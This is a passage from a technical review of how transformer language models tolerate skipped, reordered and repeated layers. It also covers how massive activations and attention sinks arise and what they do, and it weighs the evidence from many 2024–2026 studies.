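Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the first half of Llama 3.1 70B considerably changed the later layers' updates. Skipping one in the second half changed them little, even though it altered the model's prediction about as much as skipping an earlier layer did. The late layers therefore matter to the prediction but work mostly independently of each other. Csordás and colleagues also skipped layers only at earlier tokens and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping layers in the second half had almost no effect, except for a few at the very top. The researchers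 conclude that the second half mainly refines the prediction of the immediate next token.

The newer Qwen 3 32B doesn't follow this pattern. Skipping an early layer barely affected the other early layers at later tokens. The model seems to collect information in the residual stream and combine it across tokens only from about layer 40, with one layer doing much of the gathering. The late layers also have little effect on later tokens, but the relative size of the updates doesn't drop in the second half as it does in Llama 3.1 70B.

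Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues (2026), in *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas*, skipped every possible block of consecutive layers in the 36-layer Qwen3-8B and measured accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy collapsed when the skipped block included layers from both sides of layer 6. It stayed roughly unchanged only when the skipped layers were from about layer 25 onwards. When the output head was applied at each layer, the similarity between the resulting predictions changed at the same two places.

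The layers that can be removed from this model with the least harm come later than in the 2024 experiments. The scoring may be one reason, because it only compares the probabilities of the answer letters. If late layers mostly refine probabilities, removing them can leave the highest-scoring letter unchanged but still damage text prediction.

Westerhoff and colleagues then tested whether individual questions need the full network. Following a method called Polar, they searched for sequences of skipped and repeated blocks that gave the right answer to mathematics questions. In five of six models, 50.5% to 91% of the questions that the search solved, depending on model and difficulty, could be answered correctly with fewer layer executions than a normal pass. In the sixth, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, the figure was 39% to 45%.

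The search tries many layer sequences for each question and keeps those that happen to produce the known answer, so these figures do not show that the omitted layers were unnecessary. In a fairer comparison, rearranging layers was only moderately better than ordinary sampling as a way of getting varied answers. With a fixed set of five sequences chosen using other questions, at least one gave the right answer on 43% of test questions, compared with 37% for five random samples from the unmodified model.

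The successful sequences were also fragile. When a sequence with several changes had corrected a wrong answer, undoing one change brought the error back in 44.5% to 66.8% of cases, depending on the model. Some improvements had little to do with reasoning. Using one fixed sequence for all questions clearly raised accuracy only in Qwen3-32B, where it made the model finish its answer within a 50-token limit.

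Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2026), in *From Growing to Looping*, offer a more direct test of the link between a shared format and tolerance. They trained four models, each of which runs 24 layers per token:

| Model | Different layers | How the 24 layers arise | LAMBADA accuracy before any swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 24 | Trained at full depth | 50.1% |
| Depth-grown | 24 | Middle layers duplicated during training, then free to diverge | 51.4% |
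| Fully looped | 4 | The same four layers run six times | 42.4% |
| Looped in the middle | 12 | Four separate layers at each end, with four others run four times between them | 47.5% |

They then swapped layers in the middle of each model and tested it on LAMBADA and on small puzzles in which one variable takes its value from another. Swapping either single layers or blocks of two reduced the fully looped model's accuracy far more than that of the other three. The model looped only in the middle was about as robust as the standard one.

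The fully looped model uses the same weights at six different depths, so training forces its layers to work with the stream at many stages of processing. Of the models in these experiments, it comes closest to having a guaranteed common format, yet reordering harms it most. A likely reason is that its four layers have to divide all the work between them, so the order within each cycle matters. Whatever the cause, layers can share a format and still be hard to reorder, so a failed swap is not good evidence that two layers use different formats.

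### Is a shared format the explanation?

Within one model, a shared format means that a layer can properly use the residual stream from other depths, not just that the layers share coordinates. The experiments support this to some extent for middle layers, but part of the models' tolerance to skipping, swapping and reordering layers has other causes.

If a layer changes the stream only slightly, the model can do without it, whatever format the layer uses. Small updates therefore help explain why skipping layers does little harm, but not why running them in the wrong order works better than skipping them. A layer that couldn't use an unfamiliar input would add noise, and the results with copies of the centre layer show that unsuitable updates can be much worse than skipping. The advantage of random and reverse order over skipping is thus the best evidence here for a shared format.

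This argument has a gap, because part of a layer's update may be nearly the same for every input. The layer would supply that part wherever it ran, and the model might need it even if the rest of the update were useless. To check, one could replace each middle layer with its average update and see whether this works as well as running the layers in random order. Lad and colleagues and Sun and colleagues compared reordering only with removing layers, so their results don't show how much of reordering's advantage comes from the constant part.

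Redundancy also explains some of the tolerance, at least in the first half of the network, where Lad and colleagues found that neighbouring feed-forward sublayers do overlapping work. It is a weaker explanation for the second half, where the outputs of neighbouring feed-forward sublayers were nearly at right angles and Csordás and colleagues found that skipping individual late layers clearly affected the prediction.

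Later layers may also compensate for a missing one, which researchers call self-repair. They can do little of this in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, where skipping a layer barely changes the later layers' updates. Skipping a layer in the first half changes them a lot, but the measurement covers only the size of the change, so it is unclear whether the change repairs the damage or spreads it. An experimenter could test this by skipping a layer while holding all later updates at their original values. If the predictions became worse than after an ordinary skip, the later layers had been compensating.

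If two layers hardly respond to each other's output, swapping them changes almost nothing, even if they don't share a format for what they add to the stream. They only need to read the information that earlier layers left there and write something the output head can use. Because late layers are independent in this way, successful swaps in the second half of a model are weaker evidence of a common format than successful swaps in the first half, where layers do build on each other's results. However, Sun and colleagues reordered layers mainly in Llama 2 and BERT, while Csordás and colleagues measured dependence in different models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3.

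### Why mathematics and reasoning suffer more

In most arrangements that Sun and colleagues tried, GSM8K and ARC scores fell fastest. When the middle layers ran in parallel, scores fell gradually on every benchmark except GSM8K. In one example, the altered model had to find the total cost of three sets of clothes, each with shorts at $16.50, trousers at $22.50 and shoes at $42. It set up the right calculation but gave 3 × 16.50 as 50.50 and 3 × 42 as 142, and its final answer was $192.50 instead of $243.

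Sun and colleagues suggest that reasoning requires a sequence of steps within a single pass through the network, so a layer that runs too early lacks the intermediate result it needs. Choosing a plausible ending for a story would depend less on such steps.

Csordás and colleagues looked for these sequences but did not find them. If a model solved a problem by building each step on the previous one, harder problems should make more use of later layers. They calculated the average position of the layers that mattered most for later tokens, using 20 problems at each level of difficulty. The average did not rise with the difficulty of mathematics problems or with the number of facts a question required the model to combine. This is evidence against models using extra depth for extra steps, but they could still have a procedure for arithmetic that always takes the same number of layers and breaks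 when their order changes.

Part of the difference may come from the test formats. On HellaSwag, the model only has to pick the most likely of several given endings, whereas on GSM8K it has to generate a solution in which many tokens must be exactly right. If a solution contains 20 critical tokens and the altered model gets each one right with probability 0.95, it gets all 20 right only 36% of the time. This can't explain the decline on ARC, which is also multiple choice.

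Mathematical answers may also switch more easily between right and wrong. Westerhoff and colleagues found that changing the layer sequence corrected wrong answers about 1.5 times as often when they were already close to the right one. If many correct answers are equally close to being wrong, a small disturbance will make them wrong even if the calculation doesn't depend on the order of the layers. Giving the altered models the same mathematics problems in multiple-choice form would show how much of the decline comes from having to write out a long solution.

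## Repeating layers without retraining

Repeating layers mostly avoids a weakness of skipping tests, in which later layers may fail only because they lack the skipped layer's output. In a repetition test, the model runs a block of layers, feeds the result back into the block's first layer, and runs the block again. On the second pass, that layer receives its usual input plus the updates the block added on the first pass. If it can't use this input, missing information is unlikely to be the reason.

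If a block adds F(x) to the residual stream x, one pass gives x + F(x), and two passes give x + F(x) + F(x + F(x)). The block computes the last term from its own output, so whether that term is useful depends on the block's input and output sharing a format. Even a well-formed second update can change the stream too much, as happened when Sun and colleagues replaced the middle layers of Llama 2 7B with copies of one layer.

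### A leaderboard winner with seven repeated layers

In mid-2024, RYS-XLarge took first place on Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked openly available models on six benchmarks. The model contained no newly trained weights, as *LLM Neuroanatomy* (Ng, 2026) explained two years later. David Noel Ng had taken a fine-tuned version of Qwen2-72B and run seven of its middle layers twice. The unmodified model's average score, listed on its Hugging Face page, was 43.61. Repeating the layers raised it to 44.75.

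Ng found the block by trying every possible pair of first and last layers and measuring the change in score on two small tests, one of hard arithmetic questions and one of scenarios from EQ-Bench, which tests emotional understanding. Neither test was part of the leaderboard, so the leaderboard score was a fair check on the chosen block.

Repeating a single layer almost never helped. Ng thinks the middle layers form circuits of several steps, so repeating one step achieves little. Repeating blocks that extended too far towards either end of the model also failed. According to Ng, these blocks include layers that convert words into an internal representation or back into words, so the second pass starts from the wrong kind of input.

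Ng's follow-up, *LLM Neuroanatomy II* (2026), repeated the search on the 64-layer Qwen3.5-27B. Repeating blocks of middle layers helped again, but the result for single layers changed. In the final tests, repeating layer 33 alone gave 87% of the best combined gain, which required repeating eight layers. Ng still attributes the gain to a circuit centred on layers 30 to 34. However, if most of the benefit comes from one layer, the block does not need to run as a whole.

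Ng also looked for the common format directly, using a fact and a line of verse, each in English and Chinese. Between about layers 10 and 50, the model's representation of a text was more similar to that of its translation than to that of the other text in the same language. Ng infers that these layers work in a language-independent space, and that this is why they can take their own output as input. But the experiment compares different texts at the same layer, so it cannot show whether layer 30 can use layer 40's output.

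Part of the pattern also comes from the way the similarities were calculated. Ng subtracted the average of the four vectors before comparing them, which makes them sum to zero. Four vectors of equal length that sum to zero have pairwise cosines averaging −1/3, so some pairs had to be negative whether or not the model separates content from language.

### Damped repetition

In *Training-Free Looped Transformers*, Chen and colleagues found that plain repetition could ruin small models. When they ran a four-layer block of Qwen3-0.6B four times, perplexity on LAMBADA rose from about 13 to 1,054. Their remedy is the damped loop described earlier. With two half-steps mixed equally with the normal output, the stream after the block is

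x + ¾ F(x) + ¼ F(x + ½ F(x))

The second pass starts halfway between the block's usual input and its usual output, and its update replaces a quarter of the first update. If the second update is as long as the first but at right angles to it, the stream ends up 0.35 of an update's length from where a single pass would leave it, whereas plain repetition would move it a full update's length. A damped loop can therefore be harmless even if the second pass produces nothing useful.

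Chen and colleagues apply the method in two ways. Block mode runs the whole block and then starts again from its first layer, which tests compatibility across several layers. Layer mode doesn't test this, because it runs each layer several times before moving on, so a layer gets back only its own output.

They recommend layer mode for mixture-of-experts models, in which a gate sends each token to a few of many feed-forward networks, called experts. On a second pass through the block, the slightly changed stream can make the gate pick different experts. For Moonlight-16B-A3B, switching from block to layer mode turned a loss of 1.45 points on ARC-Challenge into a gain of 0.51. But the best results for Qwen1.5-MoE came from block mode.

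Across 45 combinations of model and benchmark, 27 scores rose by more than 0.3 points, 12 stayed within 0.3, and 6 fell by more than 0.3. The largest gain was on MMLU-Pro, where Qwen3-4B-Instruct went from 57.1% to 59.8%. The effect depended on how many layers were repeated. In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, repeating four middle layers raised a 16-benchmark average by 0.55 points, repeating six lowered it by 0.82, and repeating all 28 lowered it by 27.7.

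Simple half-steps scored higher than three standard solvers that approximate a differential equation more accurately. This counts against the idea that the gains come from following an underlying smooth path more closely.

### Which layers can run twice

Westerhoff and colleagues repeated every possible block of Qwen3-8B once, without damping, and measured accuracy on part of MMLU-Pro. As with skipping, accuracy collapsed when the block included layers from both sides of layer 6. Repeating layers 18–22 gave the highest accuracy, which was better than the unmodified model's.

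Sukthanker and Cameron (2026), in *There Is No Free Loop*, used damped loops and found a similar limit in the same model. They looped a seven-layer window at 17 positions in the network and averaged accuracy on GSM8K, MATH-500 (a set of competition mathematics problems) and MMLU-Pro. Windows that started in the first seven layers broke the model. Those starting at layers 8 to 16 helped, and deeper ones were neutral or harmful.

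The failures in early layers are stronger evidence than the successes in later layers, because damping protects a model from moderately bad updates. Almost all the failed windows also cross the boundary at layer 6, so the two studies may have found the same obstacle. One possible cause is a change of format at that boundary. Another is that a layer near it writes very large values into the stream, which a second pass would write again.

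The best blocks usually lie near the middle of the model. In this table, layer numbers start at 0, and relative depth is the depth of the block's centre.

| Model | Best block | Relative depth | Basis for the choice | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 26–33 | 0.46 | Arithmetic and emotional understanding | *LLM Neuroanatomy II* |
| Qwen3-8B | 18–22 | 0.56 | Part of MMLU-Pro | Westerhoff and colleagues |
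| Qwen3-8B | 13–19 | 0.44 | Loss on held-out text | Sukthanker and Cameron |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 15–18 | 0.46 | Average of 16 benchmarks | Chen and colleagues |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 4–7 | 0.34 | GPQA, a set of hard science questions | Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-4B-Base | 1–8 | 0.14 | Loss on held-out text | Sukthanker and Cameron |

Results for Qwen3.5 models disagree about which layers to repeat. Ng found that the useful layers to repeat in the 27B model were in the middle. In the smaller base models, Sukthanker and Cameron's search selected a window at the very start, and looping windows that started at layers 13 to 20 made predictions worse than not looping. The two searches differed in their measures and in the size and training of their models, and any of these could explain the disagreement. Eyal and colleagues (2025) also found that early layers were the better choice when they duplicated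 only the attention layers.

Training can make layers easier to repeat. Kapl and colleagues repeated a block of four middle layers in their depth-grown model, which had never been run in a loop, and accuracy rose on some reasoning puzzles. But the model's middle layers had started out as copies of one another, so they were more likely than most layers to work well on each other's outputs.

### Choosing the best block on a small test

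A 64-layer model has 2,080 possible blocks. If none of them had any effect and each measurement had an independent random error of 0.05, the best block would still appear to gain about 0.17. Overlapping blocks have related errors, which lowers this figure, but the best-scoring block's measured gain will usually still exceed its true gain.

Ng's data show a drop of this kind. The search used 16 arithmetic questions and 16 emotional scenarios, each scored from 0 to 1. On the sum of the two scores, the best single block gained 0.210 and the best combination of several blocks gained 0.240. Ng then retested 397 of the most promising arrangements on 120 questions and 139 scenarios. The highest gain fell to 0.129 and came from a different block. Some of the drop may come from the new arithmetic test, which had a smaller share of cube roots, but a gain of 0.129 on much larger tests is still evidence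 of a real effect.

A small test can also miss good candidates. In the search on 16 scenarios, repeating a single layer never raised the emotional score by more than 0.013, but repeating layer 33 raised it by 0.095 on the larger set.

Chen and colleagues had the same problem with 16 benchmarks. In two small models, they found blocks that beat their standard choice by about one point on the average score but lost 1.2 and 1.4 points on MMLU, so they left these blocks out of their main results. Their main text describes one fixed recipe with no tuning for individual cases, but an appendix describes a search over about 720 combinations of position, width and number of passes. The reported gains come from the best setting for each case.

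Their test on Qwen3-30B-A3B is cleaner because they fixed the block in advance. The model gained 1.14 points on CommonsenseQA and less than a point on the other benchmarks they list, but lost 1.5 points on GPQA-Diamond with the same setting. The appendix table also omits benchmarks where neither of the two settings they tried improved the score.

Loss on ordinary text gives a much larger test, but a lower loss doesn't always mean a better model. Sukthanker and Cameron found a loop that lowered the perplexity of Qwen3-1.7B by 17.1%. The model had been overconfident, and the loop helped only by spreading its probabilities more evenly. Raising the temperature, a number that divides the scores before the softmax, has the same effect without a loop, and it lowered the unmodified model's perplexity by 27.4%. With each version at its own best temperature, the looped model's perplexity was 12.2%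 worse, and its accuracy on MATH-500 was 59.2%, compared with 68.2% for the unmodified model.

They therefore compared candidate loops only after finding the best temperature for each. In Qwen3-8B, this measure ranked the 17 window placements in nearly the same order as the benchmarks did, with a rank correlation of 0.90. It was more useful for excluding harmful loops than for predicting gains. The loops selected with it had better perplexity at every size from 1.7B to 32B, but accuracy clearly improved only at 8B.

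Choosing a separate layer sequence for each question makes overfitting even more likely. Westerhoff and colleagues found that sequences selected on MMLU-Pro had adapted to the position of the correct option, not to its content. They also found that the small network the Polar method trains to choose a sequence for each question helped on the original data only by repairing the format of answers, and one fixed sequence did this better. When the prompt already ensured the correct format, the network's first choice was always the normal order of layers.

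### What the extra computation buys

Repeating m of a model's N layers multiplies the computation per token by (N + m)/N, so nine extra layer runs in a 36-layer model increase that computation by 25%. Sukthanker and Cameron argue that a loop must beat both the same model without the loop, including any extra training, and the best other use of the same computation.

For the frozen Qwen3-8B, a loop with this much computation raised GSM8K accuracy from 89.4% to 91.4% and MATH-500 accuracy from 76.0% to 76.6%. Neither change was statistically significant, although the GSM8K gain was close (p = 0.06). Qwen3-14B, which took about 1.3 times as long as the looped model, scored 80.2% on MATH-500. A loop with more computation significantly improved accuracy on GSM8K and MMLU-Pro but made the 8B model 1.8 times slower. The unmodified 14B model was both faster and more accurate than this slower looped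 model on MATH-500 and MMLU-Pro, but not on GSM8K.

Light training removed most of the loop's advantage. Before training, Qwen3-8B scored 92.0% on GSM8K with one loop and 88.7% unmodified. After both versions received the same short training, their scores were within a point of each other, so the model could learn most of what the loop added without running any layer twice.

Sukthanker and Cameron also trained Qwen3.5 base models with and without loops. Only the smallest model, with 0.8 billion parameters, passed both comparisons. Its average on GSM8K and MATH-500 rose from 44.2% to 48.3%. Part of the gain came from finishing more answers before the token limit, but on GSM8K problems that both versions finished, the looped version got 79.1% right and the unlooped version 75.6%. At 4B and 9B, the loops brought no significant gain. They conclude that adding a loop to a trained model is worthwhile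 only when the model is small and its parameter count can't grow.

The verdict may not extend to other designs. A month later, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) reported much larger gains in *Unlocking the Power of Loops in Pretrained LLMs with Loop Residuals*. At twice the computation per token, their looped Qwen3-8B averaged 51.5% on five mathematics and coding benchmarks, compared with 42.9% for the same model fine-tuned without a loop. They changed the architecture so that repeated layers could use the outputs of earlier passes directly. Because they also trained the looped model, their result doesn't show how well frozen layers work when repeated.

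### Why a gain differs from tolerance

If accuracy does not fall after a block is repeated, the block may have processed its own output correctly and had little to add, or it may have processed it incorrectly and introduced an error too small to affect accuracy. Damping makes the second explanation more likely. An improvement that holds on new test data makes it less likely, because arbitrary changes to a trained model rarely help. But the improvement can still come from better-calibrated probabilities or better-formatted answers rather than an extra step of reasoning.

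The lack of a gain is not evidence of incompatible formats either. For example, a block that always sets some value to 5 can process its own output, but running it again changes nothing. Most of the comparisons in *There Is No Free Loop* are about whether a second pass is worth the extra compute, not whether the layers can process the input.

Plain repetition is a harder test of the format, and the results are mixed. It worked for Ng's seven layers of Qwen2-72B and for layers 18–22 of Qwen3-8B, but repeating layers 13–19 of Qwen3-8B without damping cut accuracy on MATH-500 from 76.3% to 54.0%. The type of test may explain part of the difference, because MATH-500 requires long written solutions and MMLU-Pro only a choice of letter. Seven layers are also 19% of Qwen3-8B but only 9% of the 80-layer Qwen2-72B, so a second pass probably changes the residual stream more in the smaller model.

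One of Chen and colleagues' less prominent experiments comes closer to separating format from distance. They repeated layers 12–15 of Qwen3-1.7B-Base, giving the block its full output as the second input, and then blended the stream from before the block with the streams after one and two passes. With weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, the result is

x + 0.6 F(x) + 0.4 F(x + F(x))

Here the second update replaces 40% of the first, so the total change stays about the same size. The 16-benchmark average was 55.97%, compared with 55.60% for the unmodified model. When the second update replaced half of the first, the average was 55.11%. An update that the block computes from its own output can therefore replace much of its normal one. The experiment lacks a control that shrinks the first update to 60% without adding the second. If that model scored just as well, the second update would not be improving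 the results.

The evidence for a common format also covers only short distances. The successful repetitions without damping send the stream back by about four to eight layers. Repeating 12 middle layers of Qwen3-1.7B-Base lowered the average by 0.63 points even with damping. Neighbouring middle layers may well share a format that changes gradually with depth, so that a layer can use output from a few layers later but not from much later layers.

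## Massive activations and outlier dimensions

In most trained language models, an early layer writes a few very large values into the residual stream, often thousands of times the typical size. They appear in the same few dimensions regardless of the text, usually at the first token, and the model fails without them. They may explain why some blocks of layers cannot be skipped or repeated.

### Two kinds of extreme value

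Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, count a value as a massive activation if its magnitude is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median at that layer. In one measurement of Llama 2 7B, the five largest magnitudes were 2,622, 1,547, 802, 477 and 157, and the median was 0.2. Only the first four qualify, out of the roughly 40,000 values a short input produces at each layer.

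In this model, massive activations occur only in dimensions 1415 and 2533, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. In Llama 2 13B they occur only at the first token, and in Mixtral-8x7B also at words such as "and" and "of". The size of these activations hardly depends on the text. Over 100 sequences, the largest in magnitude in Llama 2 13B averaged −1,277.5, with a standard deviation of 14.6.

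An outlier dimension, by contrast, has large values at many tokens. Sun, Chen and colleagues looked for these with a test from Dettmers and colleagues (2022), which requires magnitudes above 6 in more than 25% of layers and at more than 6% of tokens. They found 10 such dimensions in Llama 2 7B and 25 in Llama 2 13B, none of which contained massive activations.

Older studies did not make this distinction. *BERT Busters* (Kovaleva and colleagues, 2021) showed that disabling a few outlier dimensions disrupts BERT. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) found values of up to 3,000 near the end of GPT-2, in a few dimensions that dominated standard similarity scores. GPT-2 also has massive activations at its first token, which may account for some of those values.

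Massive activations and outlier dimensions probably have different functions. Macocco and colleagues (2025) argue in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* that outlier dimensions make a model more likely to predict frequent tokens. Massive activations mainly affect attention.

### Sizes in different models

Chen, Tian and colleagues ran the same 5,000 texts through 24 models from eight families (*Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, 2026). The table combines some of their results with results for older models.

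| Model | Largest magnitude | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,622 | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 7,100 | Sun, Chen and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 7,968 | Chen, Tian and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 30,848 | Chen, Tian and colleagues |
| Qwen3-32B | 35,328 | Chen, Tian and colleagues |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1,512 | Chen, Tian and colleagues |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 132 | Chen, Tian and colleagues |
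| Gemma 2 2B | 2,992 | Chen, Tian and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,656 | Chen, Tian and colleagues |
| Gemma 2 27B | 157,696 | Chen, Tian and colleagues |
| Gemma 3 27B | 696,320 | Chen, Tian and colleagues |

The Gemma 2 figures come from one representative layer, so the true maxima may be higher. Even so, maxima can differ about a hundredfold within one family. The two models with "A3B" in their names, both mixture-of-experts models, had maxima 23 and 14 times lower than those of ordinary models of similar size and generation. With only two such pairs, the gap could also come from differences in training.

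By the 2024 definition, 20 of the 24 models have massive activations. Three of the four exceptions are Qwen3.5 models, whose values are small overall. The fourth, Qwen2.5-1.5B, reaches 7,968, but the median magnitude at the same token is 13.9, so the ratio is only about 570.

Studies can also disagree because they measure different tokens. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (Li and Subramani, 2025) reports a maximum of about 8,000 in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which matches the survey, but only 30 to 40 for Llama-3-8B. Yet Gahtan and colleagues found that the first token's vector in Llama-3.1-8B was up to 310 times the normal length.

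The Llama figure is probably low because Li and Subramani recorded vectors only at the words they were studying. Llama's tokenizer normally puts a special start marker before the text, and this marker is never one of those words. Qwen models normally have no such marker, so the first word of a sentence can be in the sample. The low figure is therefore poor evidence that Llama lacks massive activations.

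### From the first token to an attention sink

The first token can attend only to itself, so its attention weight is 1 in every head, and the attention sublayer reduces to multiplying it by a fixed matrix. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) argues that the early attention sublayers therefore turn almost any first token towards the same direction. In its tests of seven Llama and Qwen models, 98.4% to 99.9% of vocabulary entries developed massive activations when placed in first position. Full stops and line breaks can also develop them because they attend mostly to themselves in some early heads.

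An early feed-forward sublayer then amplifies that direction. In Llama and Qwen models, this sublayer computes

FeedForward(x) = W_down (SiLU(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

Here x is the normalized stream, the three W's are weight matrices, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The function SiLU(z) = z/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. Because the formula multiplies two quantities that both depend on x, the output can grow with the square of the input. If a neuron has a weight of 1 in both W_gate and W_up for some input dimension, an input of 1 gives 0.73 and an input of 8.8 gives about 77.

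Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, found inputs of this size in Llama-3.2-1B. In one sequence of random tokens, dimension 894 of the input to the second layer's feed-forward sublayer was 8.8 at the first token and at most about 1 at the others. They then fed random vectors to the sublayer, which produced massive activations when the largest entry was in dimension 894 but not when it was in either of two other dimensions. A single neuron accounts for nearly all of this response, and its output weights are concentrated in the few dimensions where massive activations appear.

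The details of the amplification differ between models. Sun, Canziani and colleagues treat SiLU as if it left its input unchanged, which makes the output exactly quadratic. Mao and colleagues checked this assumption in six models and found it approximately true only in Llama 2 7B.

Normalization also contributes to massive activations. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, found that in Qwen3-4B the first token's vector lines up with the dimensions with the largest gains, so it leaves the normalization step longer than the other tokens' vectors. Without this step the massive activation was much smaller, and without the feed-forward sublayer it did not last into the deeper layers.

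The studies place the amplifier in the second layer of Llama 2 7B, the fourth of Qwen2.5-7B and the seventh of Qwen3-8B. For Llama-3.1-8B, Shi and colleagues give layer 6, but Mao and colleagues found the amplifier in the second layer of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a fine-tuned version of the same model. Their different criteria for identifying the layer may explain the disagreement.

Westerhoff and colleagues found a boundary at the seventh layer of Qwen3-8B (layer 6 when counting from 0) that no skipped or repeated block could cross without a collapse in accuracy. Skipping this layer, the amplifier, would remove the massive activations, and repeating it would give it an input it never normally receives. The collapse is therefore only weak evidence that the format changes at this depth. One could test whether the disrupted activations explain the collapse by skipping or repeating the layer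 and then restoring the normal values at the first token.

Once a layer has written massive activations, the residual stream carries them forward. Later sublayers' updates to the same dimensions are typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller, so the values stay almost constant. Near the end of the network, one or more sublayers cancel the massive activations by writing similar values with the opposite sign. In Llama 2 7B, this happens in layer 31 of 32. However, Chen, Tian and colleagues found that in Gemma and Qwen3.5 the largest values grow more gradually and often peak in late layers.

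In the middle layers, normalization makes tokens with massive activations nearly identical, so the next sublayer receives almost the same vector from each, whatever the token was. Among the four values from Llama 2 7B, the ratio of 2,622 to 1,547 is 1.69 and that of 802 to 477 is 1.68, which suggests that the two pairs belong to two tokens with the same pattern at different scales. With a width of 4,096 and the other entries negligible, the root mean square is 47.6 for the first token and 14.6 for the second. Dividing by it gives magnitudes of about 55 and 33 for both tokens, and shrinks a typical entry of 0.2 to about 0.004 in the first and 0.014 in the second.

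Attention heads can use this constant vector. A head's weights must add up to 1, even when none of the available tokens is relevant. In that case, many heads put most of their weight on the first token, which researchers call an attention sink. The first token's normalized vector hardly changes from text to text, so the heads can learn to detect it, and the information they take from it is nearly constant too. Sun, Chen and colleagues conclude that the sink works like a fixed bias added to the attention output.

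Mao and colleagues tested the link by changing dimension 894 at the first token of Llama-3.2-1B, where its usual value is 8.8. Normally, the first token received 89% of the attention in the next layer. This fell to about 46% when they set the dimension to −7.5 or lower, but stayed near 89% for every value from −2.5 upwards, including zero. A strongly negative value can therefore weaken the attention sink, but the sink does not depend on the dimension having its usual value.

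### What happens when the values are removed

Sun, Chen and colleagues set the massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear. In Llama 2 7B, zeroing these four values made perplexity infinite and cut average accuracy on five benchmarks from 68.95% to 36.75%. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values did no harm. Replacing each massive activation with its average over many texts left accuracy at 68.94%. The model therefore depends on these activations, but they carry almost no information about the particular text.

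Smaller models also depend on massive activations. In *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness*, Fahradyan, Ali and colleagues (2026) zeroed the six largest values in Pythia 160M, and accuracy fell from 41.2% to 21.1%. Zeroing six random values left it at 40.6%.

Weakening the constant vector slightly may even help. In a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues took the first token's input to attention and removed the 10% of dimensions with the largest gains. The average score over five benchmarks rose from 64.4% to 64.9%, whereas removing all dimensions lowered it to 37.9%.

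### Artifact or function

A trained model can depend on massive activations even if it could have learned to do without them. To test whether models need to develop them, researchers must train models with a different design. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did this with Llama-style 7B models, each trained on 100 billion tokens. The sink ratio in the table measures how common attention sinks are.

| Training setup | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
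|---|---|---|---|
| Standard pre-norm | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Each sublayer's output also normalized | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Normalization replaced by a bounded function of each entry | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention output scaled by a gate that depends on the current token | 10.0 | 4.5% | 202 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

All five models predict text about equally well. The second and third have many attention sinks but much smaller extreme values, so sinks do not require massive activations. The last has few sinks but extreme values ten times as large as normal, so massive activations do not always produce sinks. Sun, Canziani and colleagues conclude that the two usually occur together because of the pre-norm design, not because one needs the other.

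In an earlier experiment, Sun, Chen and colleagues gave each attention head in a small GPT-2 an extra learned key and value, which the head could attend to instead of the first token. The model developed no massive activations and performed as well as the standard one. This suggests that attention in GPT-2 needs a constant, and that extreme values at the first token are only one way to supply it.

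Normalizing the sublayers' outputs does not always keep activations small. Gemma 3 uses this design and has the largest activations in the survey. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) reports that they can exceed 65,536, the limit of the 16-bit format float16, and attributes this to very large outputs from the extra normalization. The learned gains can multiply a normalized vector by any amount, so normalization limits the activations only if the gains stay moderate.

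The main attempt to show that massive activations are functional by changing the architecture is Vemula (2026), in *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust*. Vemula tested the idea that they arise because one stream has to serve as both workspace and final answer. The experimental model has two streams. Layers can write to and erase from the first, D. They can only add to the second, C, and by the end of training the output head uses C alone:

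C ← C + c · P(D)

Here c is a learned gate between 0 and 1, and P is a learned linear map. If the idea were right, C should have no extreme dimension.

In models with 290 million parameters and similar loss, C did have an outlier dimension. Its average magnitude was 7.0 times that of the median dimension, compared with 28.3 times in a standard model. It was also 3.36 times as large at the first token as on average, compared with 1.01 times in the standard model. A stronger penalty on writing to C raised this first-token ratio to 4.69. Vemula concludes that the feature is necessary, so the model recreates it wherever it stores its answer.

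The experiment is weaker evidence than this conclusion suggests. C is built from transformed copies of D, the transformation initially copies D exactly, and the extreme dimension has the same index in both streams, so the model may have just copied it. In the standard model, the extreme dimension was no larger at the first token than elsewhere, so it looks more like an outlier dimension than a massive activation. A fourth model, which normalized the vectors that determine attention weights, had a dimension ratio of 6.8 and a first-token concentration of only 0.13, and it predicted text about as well.

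Massive activations may also have functions unrelated to attention. Fahradyan and colleagues found them in a simple residual network without attention that classifies handwritten digits. They argue that a very large value makes a network more robust because it keeps neurons far from the point where they switch on or off. When they zeroed the four largest values in a small GPT, the share of predictions that survived a deliberate attack on the input fell from 59.4% to 2.0%. Ordinary accuracy also fell, from 63.5% to 26.0%, so some of the lost robustness may reflect general damage. *Towards Understanding Massive Activations in Attention Sink Mechanism* proposes that massive activations and sinks together stop attention from mixing the tokens too much.

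The evidence best fits the view that trained models use massive activations but did not have to develop them. None of the alternative designs shows that an existing model can do without them, and stitching has to work with existing models.

### Why the values sit in single dimensions

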